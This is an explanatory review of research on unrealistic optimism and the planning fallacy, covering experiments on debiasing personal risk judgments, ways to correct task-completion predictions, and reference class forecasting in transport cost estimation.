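# Reducing optimism bias: which interventions work

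## Unrealistic optimism and attempts to reduce it in judgments of personal risk

Unrealistic optimism, or optimism bias, is the tendency to expect a better outcome than the evidence or the eventual result warrants. It affects judgments about illness, accidents, divorce and exams. It also affects forecasts of how long one's own work will take. In what psychologists call the planning fallacy, people expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that similar projects usually ran late. In 1980 Neil Weinstein, a psychologist at Rutgers University, reported that most college students in his sample thought themselves less likely than other students to divorce or develop a drinking problem, and more likely to own a home and live past 80. In *Optimistic Bias*, Klein treats that paper as the first demonstration of the effect.

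Health researchers took an interest in unrealistic optimism because, in most theories of health behaviour, people take precautions only if they feel personally vulnerable. Someone who thinks a warning concerns other people may well ignore it. So the search for debiasing methods, which are procedures for reducing a systematic error in judgment, had a practical purpose from the start.

### Measuring optimism

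People can be too optimistic about their own chances compared with an objective standard. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* gives the example of a person who overestimates their chance of winning a lottery. People can also show comparative optimism, judging their own risk to be lower than that of similar people. Most of the research concerns comparative optimism. Klein's explanation is that it is easier to demonstrate, because researchers do not need to know anyone's true risk.

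Researchers measure unrealistic optimism in two ways. With the direct method, people answer one question about how their chances compare with those of the average person of their age and sex, typically on a scale from -3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). For a bad event, a group mean below zero counts as comparative optimism. With the indirect method, people rate their own risk and the average person's risk separately, and the researcher subtracts the first rating from the second.

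Either way, the finding is about groups. Klein notes that a woman who puts her risk of breast cancer below average may be right if she has no risk factors for it. But a whole group looks wrong when it places itself below its own average. *The effect of target group size on risk judgments and unrealistic optimism* gives one argument for the term "comparative optimism", which is that it is usually impossible to call a single person's estimate unrealistic without having measured that person's risk.

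The direct method makes it hard to tell how a debiasing intervention worked. If the group mean moves towards zero, people may have raised their estimate of their own risk or lowered their estimate of everyone else's, and the single answer doesn't show which. In *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd (2001) reviewed the literature with this problem in mind. They concluded that, in the few studies with objective data, the gap came more from overestimating other people's risk than from underestimating one's own. Where that is the case, frightening people about their own risk does not correct the main error.

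A further distinction is between bias, which is the average error, and accuracy, which can be measured by the average size of the errors regardless of direction. Suppose one job finishes on the day forecast and another finishes 20 days late. The errors are 0 and +20 days, so the bias is 10 days and the average size of the errors is also 10 days. Adding 10 days to both forecasts changes the errors to -10 and +10. The bias is now zero, but the average size of the errors is still 10 days. An intervention can therefore remove a group's optimism bias without making its forecasts more accurate on average.

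### Weinstein's successes and the failures of 1995

Weinstein suspected that egocentrism was part of the cause. He thought people know what they do to stay out of trouble but forget that others do much the same. In a second experiment in the 1980 paper, he had female students list reasons why good things were more likely, and bad things less likely, to happen to them, then read five other students' lists. Their comparative optimism fell but did not disappear, as Miles and Scaife (2003) point out in *Optimistic bias and food*. In 1982, Weinstein and Elizabeth Lachendro got a similar reduction by asking people to think of risk factors from the other person's perspective.

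The 1983 experiment is the most informative of the early ones because it separated thinking about risk factors from learning about other people. Weinstein randomly assigned men and women to three groups. The control group compared its chances with those of the average student of the same sex. The second group first considered its own standing on each of a list of relevant risk factors. The third group saw the same list and how other students had answered. The hazards included five that usually produce strong comparative optimism (diabetes, heart attack, drinking problems, suicide and lung cancer) and others, such as ulcers and tooth decay, that produce little or none.

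Information about peers markedly reduced the bias for the five hazards where it was strong, but mostly had little effect on the bias for the others. Considering only their own risk factors made people more optimistic about both kinds of hazard. This is a problem for health leaflets, which consist largely of risk factors for readers to think about.

Weinstein and William Klein then tried to build on this and largely failed. In *Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions* (2002), which first appeared in 1995, they varied how people received risk-factor information, but the bias persisted. According to Miles and Scaife, people in the second study who received risk factors without information about where others stood on them became more optimistic, as in 1983. Miles and Scaife also count the first study among several in which people rated themselves more favourably than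 others on the risk factors themselves, which across those studies included greasy food, alcohol and cholesterol.

The 1983 intervention most likely worked when the later ones did not because it gave people information about their peers. People who see only a list of risk factors can interpret it in their own favour. They notice the precautions they take and assume that others take fewer. Figures on what others do prevent that assumption. The best evidence for this explanation comes from the 1983 experiment, which ran both conditions side by side with random assignment, and the second study of 1995 is consistent with it. Klein puts more weight on motivation. In his account, flattering beliefs about personal risk are hard to shift because people defend them when challenged. The two explanations are compatible, since people who want to feel safe can interpret ambiguous risk factors in a way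 that supports that feeling.

A study of female US Marines shows the same mechanism with better measures. Meg Gerrard and colleagues (1991) asked some of the Marines to review their sexual history, listing each episode of intercourse and the contraception they had used, before estimating their risk of an unplanned pregnancy. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd report that the review lowered the women's estimates of their own risk but did not change their estimates for others. Unusually, Gerrard's team could also check the estimates for accuracy by comparing them with the pregnancy rate in a similar sample of Marines, and the women who had done the review underestimated their risk.

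This makes the early successes look more modest. The experiments of 1980, 1982 and 1983 all used the direct method, so it is unclear whether the students came to see themselves as more at risk or their peers as less at risk. Other ways of shrinking the gap change how people see their peers' risk. Comparative optimism falls when people compare themselves with a close friend instead of the average student. In three of the four studies that allowed a test of this, people rated the friend's risk lower than the average student's, but their estimates of their own risk did not change. If people take precautions based on how large they think their own risk is, lowering their estimates of others' risk may not change their behaviour. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd leave open the possibility that perceived relative risk also affects behaviour.

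Anxiety seems to be the main thing that raises people's estimates of their own risk. Kevin Taylor and James Shepperd (1998) told students that they were being tested for a serious medical condition. While the students expected results in three or four weeks, they thought themselves less likely than average to test positive. When they learned that the results would arrive in a few moments, this optimism disappeared, although their actual risk had not changed. Differences in anxiety accounted for the shift. Experiencing a disaster can also reduce optimism, though rather briefly. Students at a Californian university surveyed three days after an earthquake showed no comparative optimism about natural disasters, but a different group at the same university showed it three months after the earthquake.

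Rothman, Klein and Weinstein (1996) gave female students figures for how often events such as divorce or depression happen to American women. Some saw the true figures, and others saw figures that were too high or too low. The students' estimates of their own risk rose and fell with these figures. Students who saw exaggerated figures still placed themselves clearly below the stated average, while those who saw figures that were too low placed themselves at or slightly above it, and so showed no comparative optimism. If researchers measured only the gap between self and others, they would therefore count misleadingly reassuring information as a successful intervention.

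### Experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic

During the pandemic, Wojciech Kulesza and colleagues in Poland tested several new interventions. One drew on a well-known finding that people asked to recall twelve examples of their own assertiveness rate themselves as less assertive than people asked for six, because twelve are hard to think of. The researchers reasoned that people who struggled to list reasons for being safe from infection might likewise conclude that they were not so safe. They asked subscribers to an online science portal for three, six or nine reasons, and a control group for none, before everyone rated their own risk and that of an average subscriber. But the more reasons people gave, the more optimistic they were. This does not quite refute the original idea, because the researchers had not checked whether listing nine reasons felt difficult. It does agree with the 1983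 study and the study of Marines, which also suggest that thinking about why one is safe tends to strengthen the belief.

Dolinski, Kulesza and colleagues (2021), in *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias*, again tested the effect of information about other people. Their participants, who were mostly women, subscribed to a Polish university's newsletter. They rated from 1 to 11 how likely they were to catch the virus, and how likely a friend of the same age and gender was to catch it. In the first experiment, with 350 people, one group read a mock newspaper article about citizens who dutifully followed the health rules, another read about citizens who ignored them, and a control group read nothing. The second experiment, with 568 people, replaced the articles with silent videos of café customers who either wore masks and kept their distance or did not.

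| Condition | Own risk | Friend's risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 5.65 | 6.22 | 0.57 |
| Article: people follow the rules | 5.99 | 6.08 | 0.09 |
| Article: people ignore the rules | 5.44 | 6.21 | 0.77 |
| No video | 6.43 | 7.14 | 0.71 |
| Video: people follow the rules | 5.18 | 5.91 | 0.73 |
| Video: people ignore the rules | 6.09 | 6.16 | 0.07 |

The article about compliance removed the bias, as Weinstein's work would predict. With the videos the pattern reversed, and only the one showing rule-breakers removed it. Dolinski and colleagues suggest that reading takes more effort and leads people to actually compare themselves with others, whereas a video of careless people alerts viewers to the danger that such people could infect them.

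The means in the table do not fit the second half of that explanation very well. If the rule-breaking video had alarmed people, their estimates of their own risk should have gone up. Instead, they were lower than those of the control group, which had watched nothing (6.09 against 6.43). The gap closed because estimates of friends' risk were lower by even more, almost a full point. In the article experiment, the gap closed mainly because own-risk estimates were about a third of a point higher. By the usual measure, both experiments eliminated unrealistic optimism, but for a public health agency the results are close to opposites.

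A third experiment, with 913 people in nine groups, crossed the medium with the behaviour and also varied whether the material concerned the general population or a small group. Comparative optimism was again absent after articles about compliance and after videos of rule-breaking. It was also absent after an article about reckless wedding guests, which the theory had not predicted. When the researchers analysed the articles together, the behaviour described made no significant difference to the bias. The video result was better supported. Dolinski and colleagues recommend that governments write about citizens who comply and film those who don't, but the evidence for this advice seems rather weak. The researchers did not record who later fell ill in any of the three experiments, so it is unknown whether any group's estimates became more accurate.

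Ludolph and Schulz (2018) reported more encouraging results in *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making*, a systematic review of 87 studies from 68 articles. They classed 60 of the 87 interventions as at least partially successful and concluded that most debiasing in health works. Optimistic bias was the most common target, addressed in 25 studies.

The total of 60 successes out of 87 pools optimism with different errors, such as framing effects (where the wording of a choice changes the decision) and the neglect of base rates, which may be easier to fix with a clearer chart. The total could be the same whether all 25 optimism studies succeeded or none did. Success also meant working "at least partially", which leaves room for a lot of failure. Susan Miles, for instance, gave people information designed to counter both stereotyped comparisons and egocentrism. It reduced comparative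 optimism about salmonella and genetic modification but had no effect for BSE, the cattle disease. That is a partial success in the ordinary sense, and so is a gap that narrows only because people lower their estimates of others' risk. The quality of the studies also varied widely, with ratings from 26.2% to 92.9%.

### The statistical objection

Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn have argued that the standard method can make people appear optimistic even when they have made no mistake, so there may have been no bias to reduce.

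Take 100 people and a disease that 10 of them will get. Suppose that everyone foresees their own fate perfectly and answers the direct question honestly. The average risk in the group is 10%. The 90 people who will stay well have a risk of zero, which is a little below average, so they answer -1. The 10 who will fall ill have a risk of 100%, which is far above average, so they answer +3, the top of the scale. The mean answer is

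(90 × -1 + 10 × 3) / 100 = -0.6.

The usual criterion classes this group as unrealistically optimistic, though nobody in it is wrong, because the response scale is too short. In percentage points, the 90 healthy people are each 10 below the average risk and the 10 sick people are each 90 above it, so the differences sum to zero (90 × -10 + 10 × 90 = 0). For the answers to sum to zero too, the sick would have to answer +9 when the healthy answer -1, but the scale stops at +3.

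The statistical objection and wishful thinking predict different results for rare good events. If the objection is right, most people will correctly say that they are a bit less likely than average to experience such an event, and the group will look pessimistic. Wishful thinkers should look optimistic about good events whether these are rare or common. Harris and colleagues tested this in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, with a design that closely followed Weinstein's 1980 study. The figures in the published *Correction* (2017) largely fit the statistical objection. For owning a home, which participants thought would happen to about 72% of people, the mean answer was +1.28. For living past 90, which they put at about 23%, it was -0.45, so on average they thought themselves less likely than others to reach that age. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that egocentrism predicts the same pattern,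 because people who think mainly about their own low chance of a rare event will forget that everyone else's chance is low too. The data do not support a general tendency to believe what one would like to be true.

Researchers who think the bias is real have several answers to this objection, some of which predate it. Miles and Scaife argued in 2003 that the bias was not an artefact of measurement, because the same people show it for some hazards and not for others, because it appears with both the direct and the indirect method, and because it appears even when one group rates their own risk and a separate group rates other people's. The first argument does not answer Harris and Hahn, whose account also predicts differences between hazards, depending on how common they are. The other two are stronger. If the 100 people in the example gave their own risk as a percentage, their answers would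 average 10%, the true average risk, and the apparent bias would disappear. It can return with short rating scales, which many of the indirect studies used.

Evidence from outside the comparative method is harder to dismiss. Simmons and Massey (2012) asked football fans and neutral observers to predict the winners of the same games, and the fans were much more likely to pick their own team, even when a correct prediction earned a large reward. Because both groups judged the same event, how common the event is can't explain the difference between them. Simmons and Massey were testing whether people really believe their optimistic predictions, and a football result isn't a personal health risk, but their finding suggests that wishes can distort a forecast.

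The objection casts more doubt on whether debiasing interventions improve people's judgments than on whether they change them. With random assignment, treatment and control groups face the same hazards and use the same scale, so a difference between them reflects a real change in the answers. But among the 100 people who foresee their fate perfectly, an intervention could bring the mean from -0.6 to zero by persuading 60 of the 90 healthy people to answer 0 instead of -1, and all 60 would then be wrong. Klein recommends that researchers judge each person's estimate against a computed risk or the actual outcome, which would settle such cases, but he notes that very few studies measure outcomes. In one that did, college students estimated their comparative risk of having unplanned sex in the coming year and reported six months later whether it had happened.

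## Predicted and actual completion times: the experiments of Buehler and colleagues

Forecasts of completion times are easier to check than estimates of personal risk. A researcher can ask students when they will hand in an essay, wait until they do, and measure the error in days.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the planning fallacy in 1979, explained it by distinguishing two ways of predicting. People who take the inside view predict from the details of the task, such as its steps and when they will do them, while people who take the outside view predict from the results of similar cases. A student taking the inside view might plan two evenings of reading and one of writing, and expect to finish an essay four days early. If she finished her last five essays the night before the deadline, she would expect to do the same with this one if she took the outside view. Kahneman and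 Tversky thought that people rely too much on the inside view. As Friesdorf (2020) notes in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, they called the neglect of results from similar cases "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction".

In a classroom survey reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), students said they had finished 68% of their earlier projects later than expected. The psychologists wanted to know why this knowledge has so little effect on the next prediction.

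### How late the students were

In their first study, Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses at the University of Waterloo in Canada. On average, the students predicted they would submit in 33.9 days. The 33 who finished took an average of 55.5 days. The other four had still not finished two semesters later, so these averages understate the delay. Fewer than a third of the students finished in the time they had predicted.

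The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. These worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met them. They were too short by an average of 6.9 days, against 21.6 for the best estimates, but the average size of the error, whether early or late, was about the same (23.2 days against 22.6). This is because the worst-case dates were closer for students who finished very late, but too late for the many who submitted within five or ten days of their best estimate.

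A second study, with 104 students, made it less likely that students in the first study had wanted to look efficient or had given dates they hoped for but did not really believe. Students predicted when they would finish one school task and one other task, such as cleaning their apartment. The school tasks took 10.7 days on average instead of the predicted 5.8. Students who knew that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, students felt 74% certain of finishing their school task on time, but only 37% did so.

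Deadlines influenced when students finished more than the students' own plans did. Students whose school task had a deadline, on average 12.9 days away, expected to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. Their finishing times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), but their predictions correlated only weakly (0.23).

### Why past delays have so little influence

In the third study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 74% of their thoughts concerned the future, and nearly all of these were plans for getting the work done. Possible problems made up 3%. Only 7% of thoughts concerned the past, and most of those were about projects that had gone well.

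People can also remember a delay and still dismiss it. An academic who gets no work done one weekend may blame a visit from the in-laws, and expect to do better next weekend because the in-laws will be away. The explanation may be true, but it leaves out whatever will interrupt next weekend. In the third study, students explained one of their own delays and one of a friend's. They attributed their own to causes that were more temporary and more specific to the project. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that the students chose which delays to describe, and may have picked ones that really were exceptional.

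### Linking past experience to the present task

The fourth study tested a remedy. Buehler's team gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline of either one or two weeks. Unknown to the students, the computer recorded when they finished. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The control group only predicted when they would finish. The recall group first reported how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and then read an instruction to keep this in mind. The linked-recall group reported the same thing, but also worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they finished as close to the deadline as usual, and described a plausible series of events, based on past experience, that would make them finish then.

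| | Control | Recall | Linked recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average underestimate, in days | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Average size of error, in days | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by predicted time | 29.3% | 38.1% | 60.0% |

Recall alone made no significant difference. Students who had just reported that they usually finish about a day before the deadline still predicted they would finish much earlier. Linked recall removed the bias and doubled the proportion of students who finished by the time they had predicted. It did this by changing their predictions, since the three groups' finishing times did not differ significantly. But the predictions were no more accurate, because students were about as likely to overestimate as to underestimate.

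We can calculate average lateness and average earliness from the table. The average size of the error is average lateness plus average earliness, and the bias is average lateness minus average earliness, where a student who finished early counts as zero days late and one who finished late counts as zero days early. In the control group, average lateness was (1.8 + 1.3) / 2 = 1.55 days and average earliness was (1.8 - 1.3) / 2 = 0.25 days. With linked recall, lateness was 1.0 day and earliness was 0.9 days, so linked recall cut lateness by about a third but more than tripled earliness. That is an improvement for a planner who loses a lot from each day's delay and little from finishing early, but it is not much use to someone who has to book the next job for the day this one ends.

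It is unclear whether the students in the linked-recall group based their predictions on the past. Their predictions did not correlate significantly with their usual finishing times, and only 12.5% mentioned past experience when they listed their thoughts. Students also finished the tutorial much earlier than they said they usually finished such assignments, so a strict outside view would have been far too pessimistic. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the exercise may have made students more cautious in general, or led them to add a margin. They could not rule out that imagining any less hopeful course of events would have had the same effect.

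In a fifth study, 123 other students each predicted when one member of the control group would finish the tutorial. They knew that person's own prediction, and also saw the person's plans, past finishing times, or both. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, but the tutorial took 6.8. Their average error was 2.7 days, against 1.8 for the people doing the work, though this difference was not statistically significant. Many more observers mentioned the person's past (48.0%, against 2.4% of the people themselves). But those who saw only the plans were nearly as cautious as the others, predicting 8.0 days, perhaps partly because they thought more about what could go wrong.

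### Later attempts to correct predictions

Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, tested whether imagining a less hopeful course of events is enough to make predictions less optimistic. Students described how they would complete an assignment in the best case, in the worst case, or realistically, and then predicted when they would actually finish. The realistic descriptions were much like the best-case ones. Students who described the worst case said they would finish 0.74 days after the deadline in that case, but predicted that they would actually finish 1.37 days before it. The other groups gave similar predictions.

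Describing both a best and a worst case did not help either, whichever came first. In another experiment, students wrote three scenarios in turn. The completion dates for the third averaged 0.94 days before the deadline, very close to the actual average of 0.98 days. Yet the students considered this scenario the least plausible, and their final predictions averaged 1.79 days before the deadline. When neutral observers read other people's scenarios for filing a tax return, they did take the pessimistic ones into account.

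This makes it less likely that linked recall worked only because students imagined a later finish. A scenario built from their own record may be harder to dismiss, although the experiments differed in other ways too. The result also suggests that a manager who wants a cautious date should ask directly for a worst-case date, since people may imagine the worst without changing their prediction.

Another remedy is to break the task into parts, which psychologists call unpacking. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans (2004) asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates, presumably because the list reminded them of presents they would otherwise have overlooked. But the effect depends on which parts people think about. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas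 asked Italian students how long it would take to format a document. Students gave lower estimates when the question mentioned quick jobs, such as adding italics, than when it mentioned no parts. The students never did the formatting, so the experiment could not show which estimates were more accurate.

*Bigger Not Better* (2014) compared people's predicted spending with their actual spending. Listing expected expenses removed the bias when people had been underestimating, but made them overestimate when their predictions had been unbiased. This unpacking seems to have raised estimates whether or not they were too low. If it does the same for time, it will help only people who would otherwise underestimate. However, Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened time estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance rather than missing knowledge.

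In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) had some participants plan by starting from completion and working back through the steps. In all four experiments, these backward planners predicted that they would finish closer to the deadline than people who planned forward or in any order they liked. Only the fourth experiment compared predictions with actual completion times. It used participants' own projects, such as renovating a bathroom, and 125 people reported finishing theirs. Backward planners finished 0.18 days later than predicted, forward planners 1.93 days later, and those who chose their own order 1.21 days later.

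Wiese and colleagues attribute the smaller bias to later predictions, but the averages for people who finished their projects only partly fit this explanation. Backward planners predicted finishing 2.82 days before the deadline, close to the 3.00 days predicted by people free to choose their order. The difference in bias between these two groups came mostly from actual completion, which was 2.64 days before the deadline for backward planners and 1.79 for the others. Neither the difference in predictions nor the difference in completion times was significant by itself, so it is hard to say whether backward planning made people more realistic or helped them finish sooner. The researchers analysed bias, not the average size of the error, though they found a slight, not quite significant sign that backward planners' predictions tracked real differences between projects better.

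Buehler, Griffin and others (2012) tried to make people more cautious, as observers are, by asking them to picture the task as an onlooker would. According to Wiese and colleagues, this may make people more willing to think about obstacles. Friesdorf lists third-person imagery, backward planning and unpacking among the methods that have had some success but have rarely removed the bias completely. The fifth study of 1994 also gives reason to doubt the approach, because its observers were more cautious but no more accurate.

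Some common workplace conditions make predictions more optimistic. Buehler, Deanna Messervey and Griffin (2005) found that people's predictions became more optimistic after they discussed a project as a group. Rewards for speed have a similar effect. For example, people who expected a tax refund were more optimistic about when they would file their return. A manager who gathers the team to agree on a date and offers a bonus for meeting an early one may therefore get a worse forecast than one who asks each person separately.

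### Do people misremember how long things took?

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) proposed instead that people do consult the past when they predict how long a task will take, but remember past tasks as having taken less time than they did. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks under two minutes and underestimate that of long ones, both when remembering and when predicting.

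If faulty memory is the cause, telling people measured times should help more than asking them to recall past tasks. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, found that such feedback made predictions more accurate in all three of their experiments, whereas linked recall in the 1994 study had only made predictions less biased. In one of the three experiments, they recruited people in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades and told them how long a task had taken others on average.

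The memory account fits projects lasting days or weeks less well. Students in the 1994 study remembered finishing assignments close to the deadline, and if anything, predictions based on this memory would have been too pessimistic for the tutorial. In Friesdorf's two studies with 322 people, participants on average recalled finishing projects slightly later than they had predicted, but being aware of this did not make their next prediction less optimistic. Friesdorf points out that earlier work on memory used tasks that people complete in one sitting. The completion date of a longer project also depends on interruptions and the person's other commitments.

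The backward-planning experiment supports this distinction. Participants predicted 17.4 hours of work on average and later reported 17.3, but they finished about a day later than predicted. They seem to have estimated the amount of work correctly but not the finish date. However, they reported the hours themselves and may have misremembered them.

In four studies with 1,425 people in total, Friesdorf also tested a more structured way to use memories of past projects. The procedure adapted reference class forecasting, which bases a forecast on the outcomes of comparable finished projects. Predictions were less optimistic in three of the four studies, so recall can reduce the bias in longer projects when the procedure makes people apply what they remember. Written records should still be more reliable, but for such projects they need to include both the completion date people first predicted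 and the actual one, because a log of hours worked would miss much of the problem.

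## Forecasting a project from the record of similar projects

Large public projects leave better records than student essays do, because their promoters have to give a cost estimate to win approval and auditors can later compare it with the final cost. Reference class forecasting normally relies on written records like these, though Friesdorf adapted it to use people's memories.

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Daniel Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members thought they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He said that about 40% had given up and that he could not think of one that had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate. The team carried on and took eight years. Bent Flyvbjerg, then a planning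 researcher at Aalborg University in Denmark, turned the question about similar teams into a forecasting procedure for transport projects.

### From past overruns to an uplift

Planners first choose a reference class of finished projects, which must be large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project. For each finished project, they divide the actual cost by the cost estimated at the decision to build, after removing inflation. They then choose an acceptable chance of overrun and use these ratios to find the uplift, the percentage they must add to the new estimate to reduce the risk to that level.

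Suppose ten finished tram lines cost 0.95, 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.30, 1.35, 1.50, 1.60 and 2.00 times their estimates. Five cost no more than 1.20 times the estimate, so a planner who accepts a 50% chance of overrun adds 20% to the estimate for a new line. Eight cost no more than 1.50 times the estimate, so a planner who accepts a 20% chance adds 50%.

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi did this for the UK Department for Transport with 46 rail projects, 172 roads, and 34 bridges and tunnels. For rail, the uplift was 40% for a 50% chance of overrun, 57% for a 20% chance and 68% for a 10% chance. From August 2004, local authorities that wanted government money for transport projects had to take these uplifts into account. Flyvbjerg recommends that funders with many projects accept a 50% chance of overrun, since savings on one project can pay for overruns on another. For a project with no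 other source of money, he recommends a lower chance. He would allow a smaller uplift only if managers can show that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors did.

### Edinburgh Tram Line 2

The first recorded use came in October 2004. The promoter of Edinburgh's Tram Line 2, a company owned by the city council, put the cost at about £320 million. This consisted of a base estimate of £255 million and a further £64 million, or 25%, for contingencies and optimism. The consultants Ove Arup, who were reviewing the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts to the base estimate instead:

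- for a 50% chance of overrun, £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million
- for a 20% chance of overrun, £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

If a budget needed a 40% uplift to have an even chance of being enough, one with only 25% added was more likely than not to be too small. Arup suspected that £357 million and £400 million were also too low, because the uplifts applied to projects at the point of decision and Line 2 was at an earlier stage, when estimates are usually less reliable.

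Nobody can check these forecasts, because Edinburgh never built Line 2 as planned. The tram line that opened in 2014 went far over budget, but it combined parts of Lines 1 and 2, so we can't infer from its cost what Line 2 would have cost. Even a completed Line 2 would have been a weak test, since one project in five should exceed a forecast with a 20% chance of overrun.

A later revision of the uplifts makes the example less clear-cut. In *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, Oxford Global Projects (2020) recalculated the figures for the same department, using a much larger database that grew out of Flyvbjerg's.

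| | Projects, 2004 | Projects, 2020 | Uplift for 50% chance of overrun, 2004 | 2020 | Uplift for 20% chance of overrun, 2004 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 355 | 40% | 19% | 57% | 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 977 | 15% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 117 | 23% | 20% | 55% | 62% |

With the 2020 rail figures, the middle forecast for Line 2 would have been £303 million and the cautious forecast £408 million. The promoter's estimate of £320 million, which looked optimistic in 2004, would have been above the middle forecast. The 18 British rail projects in the new database give a middle forecast of £286 million and a cautious forecast of £428 million. The cautious forecast is therefore fairly stable across the three reference classes, at £400 million to £428 million, but whether the promoter's estimate looks optimistic depends on the class used.

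### Have forecasts become more accurate?

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) studied 39 British transport projects that the government approved after adopting the method in 2003 and that were complete before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%. An earlier review for the Treasury, covering 50 large public projects from the previous two decades, had found an average of 38%.

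The improvement is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Of the 39 later projects, 35 were roads, and in Flyvbjerg's data roads had overrun by only about 20% on average even without the method. Part of the fall also occurred simply because the later budgets included the allowance for risk. A project that costs £138 million is 38% over a budget of £100 million but only 5% over a budget of £131 million. An uplift is meant to bring budgets closer to final costs on average, but it does not make the projects cheaper.

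Individual forecasts still weren't very accurate. Final costs ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. Park also looked at 68 American projects whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of possible outcomes from assumptions about each uncertain item. The American budgets were supposed to be sufficient 70% of the time, but only 53% of projects stayed within them. The British budgets were supposed to be sufficient half the time, and 62% of projects stayed within them. So the British budgets reflected the risk more accurately. But the British errors varied more, even after Park adjusted the budgets to the 70% level, with a standard deviation of 36 points against 27 for the American projects.

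An Australian study shows the difference between bias and accuracy more clearly. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches* (Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic, 2010) examined road projects run by a state authority that combined reference class forecasting with fixed contingencies. The authority's estimators added a percentage from a range based on past projects, and checked their estimates against historical data. The researchers compared the results with those of construction projects that had probably used conventional contingencies, and with those of water projects for which experts had estimated the uncertainty in each component.

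| Method | Projects | Average error | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 36 | -9.7% | 14.5 | about 17 |
| Conventional | 38 | +3.9% | 10.1 | about 11 |
| Component by component | 11 | -3.5% | 6.0 | about 7 |

A negative error means projects cost less than estimated. The last column, calculated here from the other two measures, combines bias and scatter and gives extra weight to large errors. The hybrid method was less accurate than the conventional one in the usual sense, because it replaced a small bias towards overruns with a larger bias towards underruns and its errors were no less scattered. Liu and colleagues call it more accurate because it more often leaves a project under budget. The comparison is rough because the three groups built different things and the conventional figures came from a survey of project managers.

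The method did better in a test by Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, where it beat Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management at forecasting cost and time. Earned value management extrapolates from a project's cost and progress so far. The test used a single construction project, according to *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a Cranfield University review of 61 articles. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four reference classes, from construction projects in general to office finishing works, and the method outperformed the other two only when the class was similar enough to the project.

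Most of the other comparisons in the Cranfield review also favour the method, but they suggest limits to its use. For 420 public buildings in Turkey, it gave the best forecasts before the design was complete, but statistical models did better afterwards. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no pressing reason to adopt it, because the road authority's forecasts were already good. The method seems to help most when planners know little about the details of a project or have a poor forecasting record.

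### Comparison classes in a forecasting tournament

None of these studies randomly assigned projects to a forecasting method, so the best randomized evidence comes from a different kind of forecasting. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to training that took less than an hour. It taught them to use comparison classes, starting from how often similar events had happened before, and other techniques such as averaging estimates and updating them on new evidence.

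The Brier score measures accuracy by adding up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, while someone who gives it 50% scores 0.5. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than the control group in all four years, by between 6% and 12%. In the second year, they averaged 0.34 and the control group 0.39. Because the score penalises errors in either direction, this was a gain in accuracy and not just a drop in optimism.

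The evidence that comparison classes produced the gain is weaker. In the first year, the group that learned about comparison classes improved by 10%, while a separate group that learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases improved by 11%. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and those who ticked comparison classes had the best scores. But they chose when to tick the box, and better forecasters may think of comparison classes more often.

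The forecasters were also predicting other people's affairs. Newby-Clark and colleagues found that neutral observers use pessimistic scenarios that people ignore when planning their own work. An hour's training might therefore help a manager less when she forecasts her own project.

### Who chooses the class, and who wants the project?

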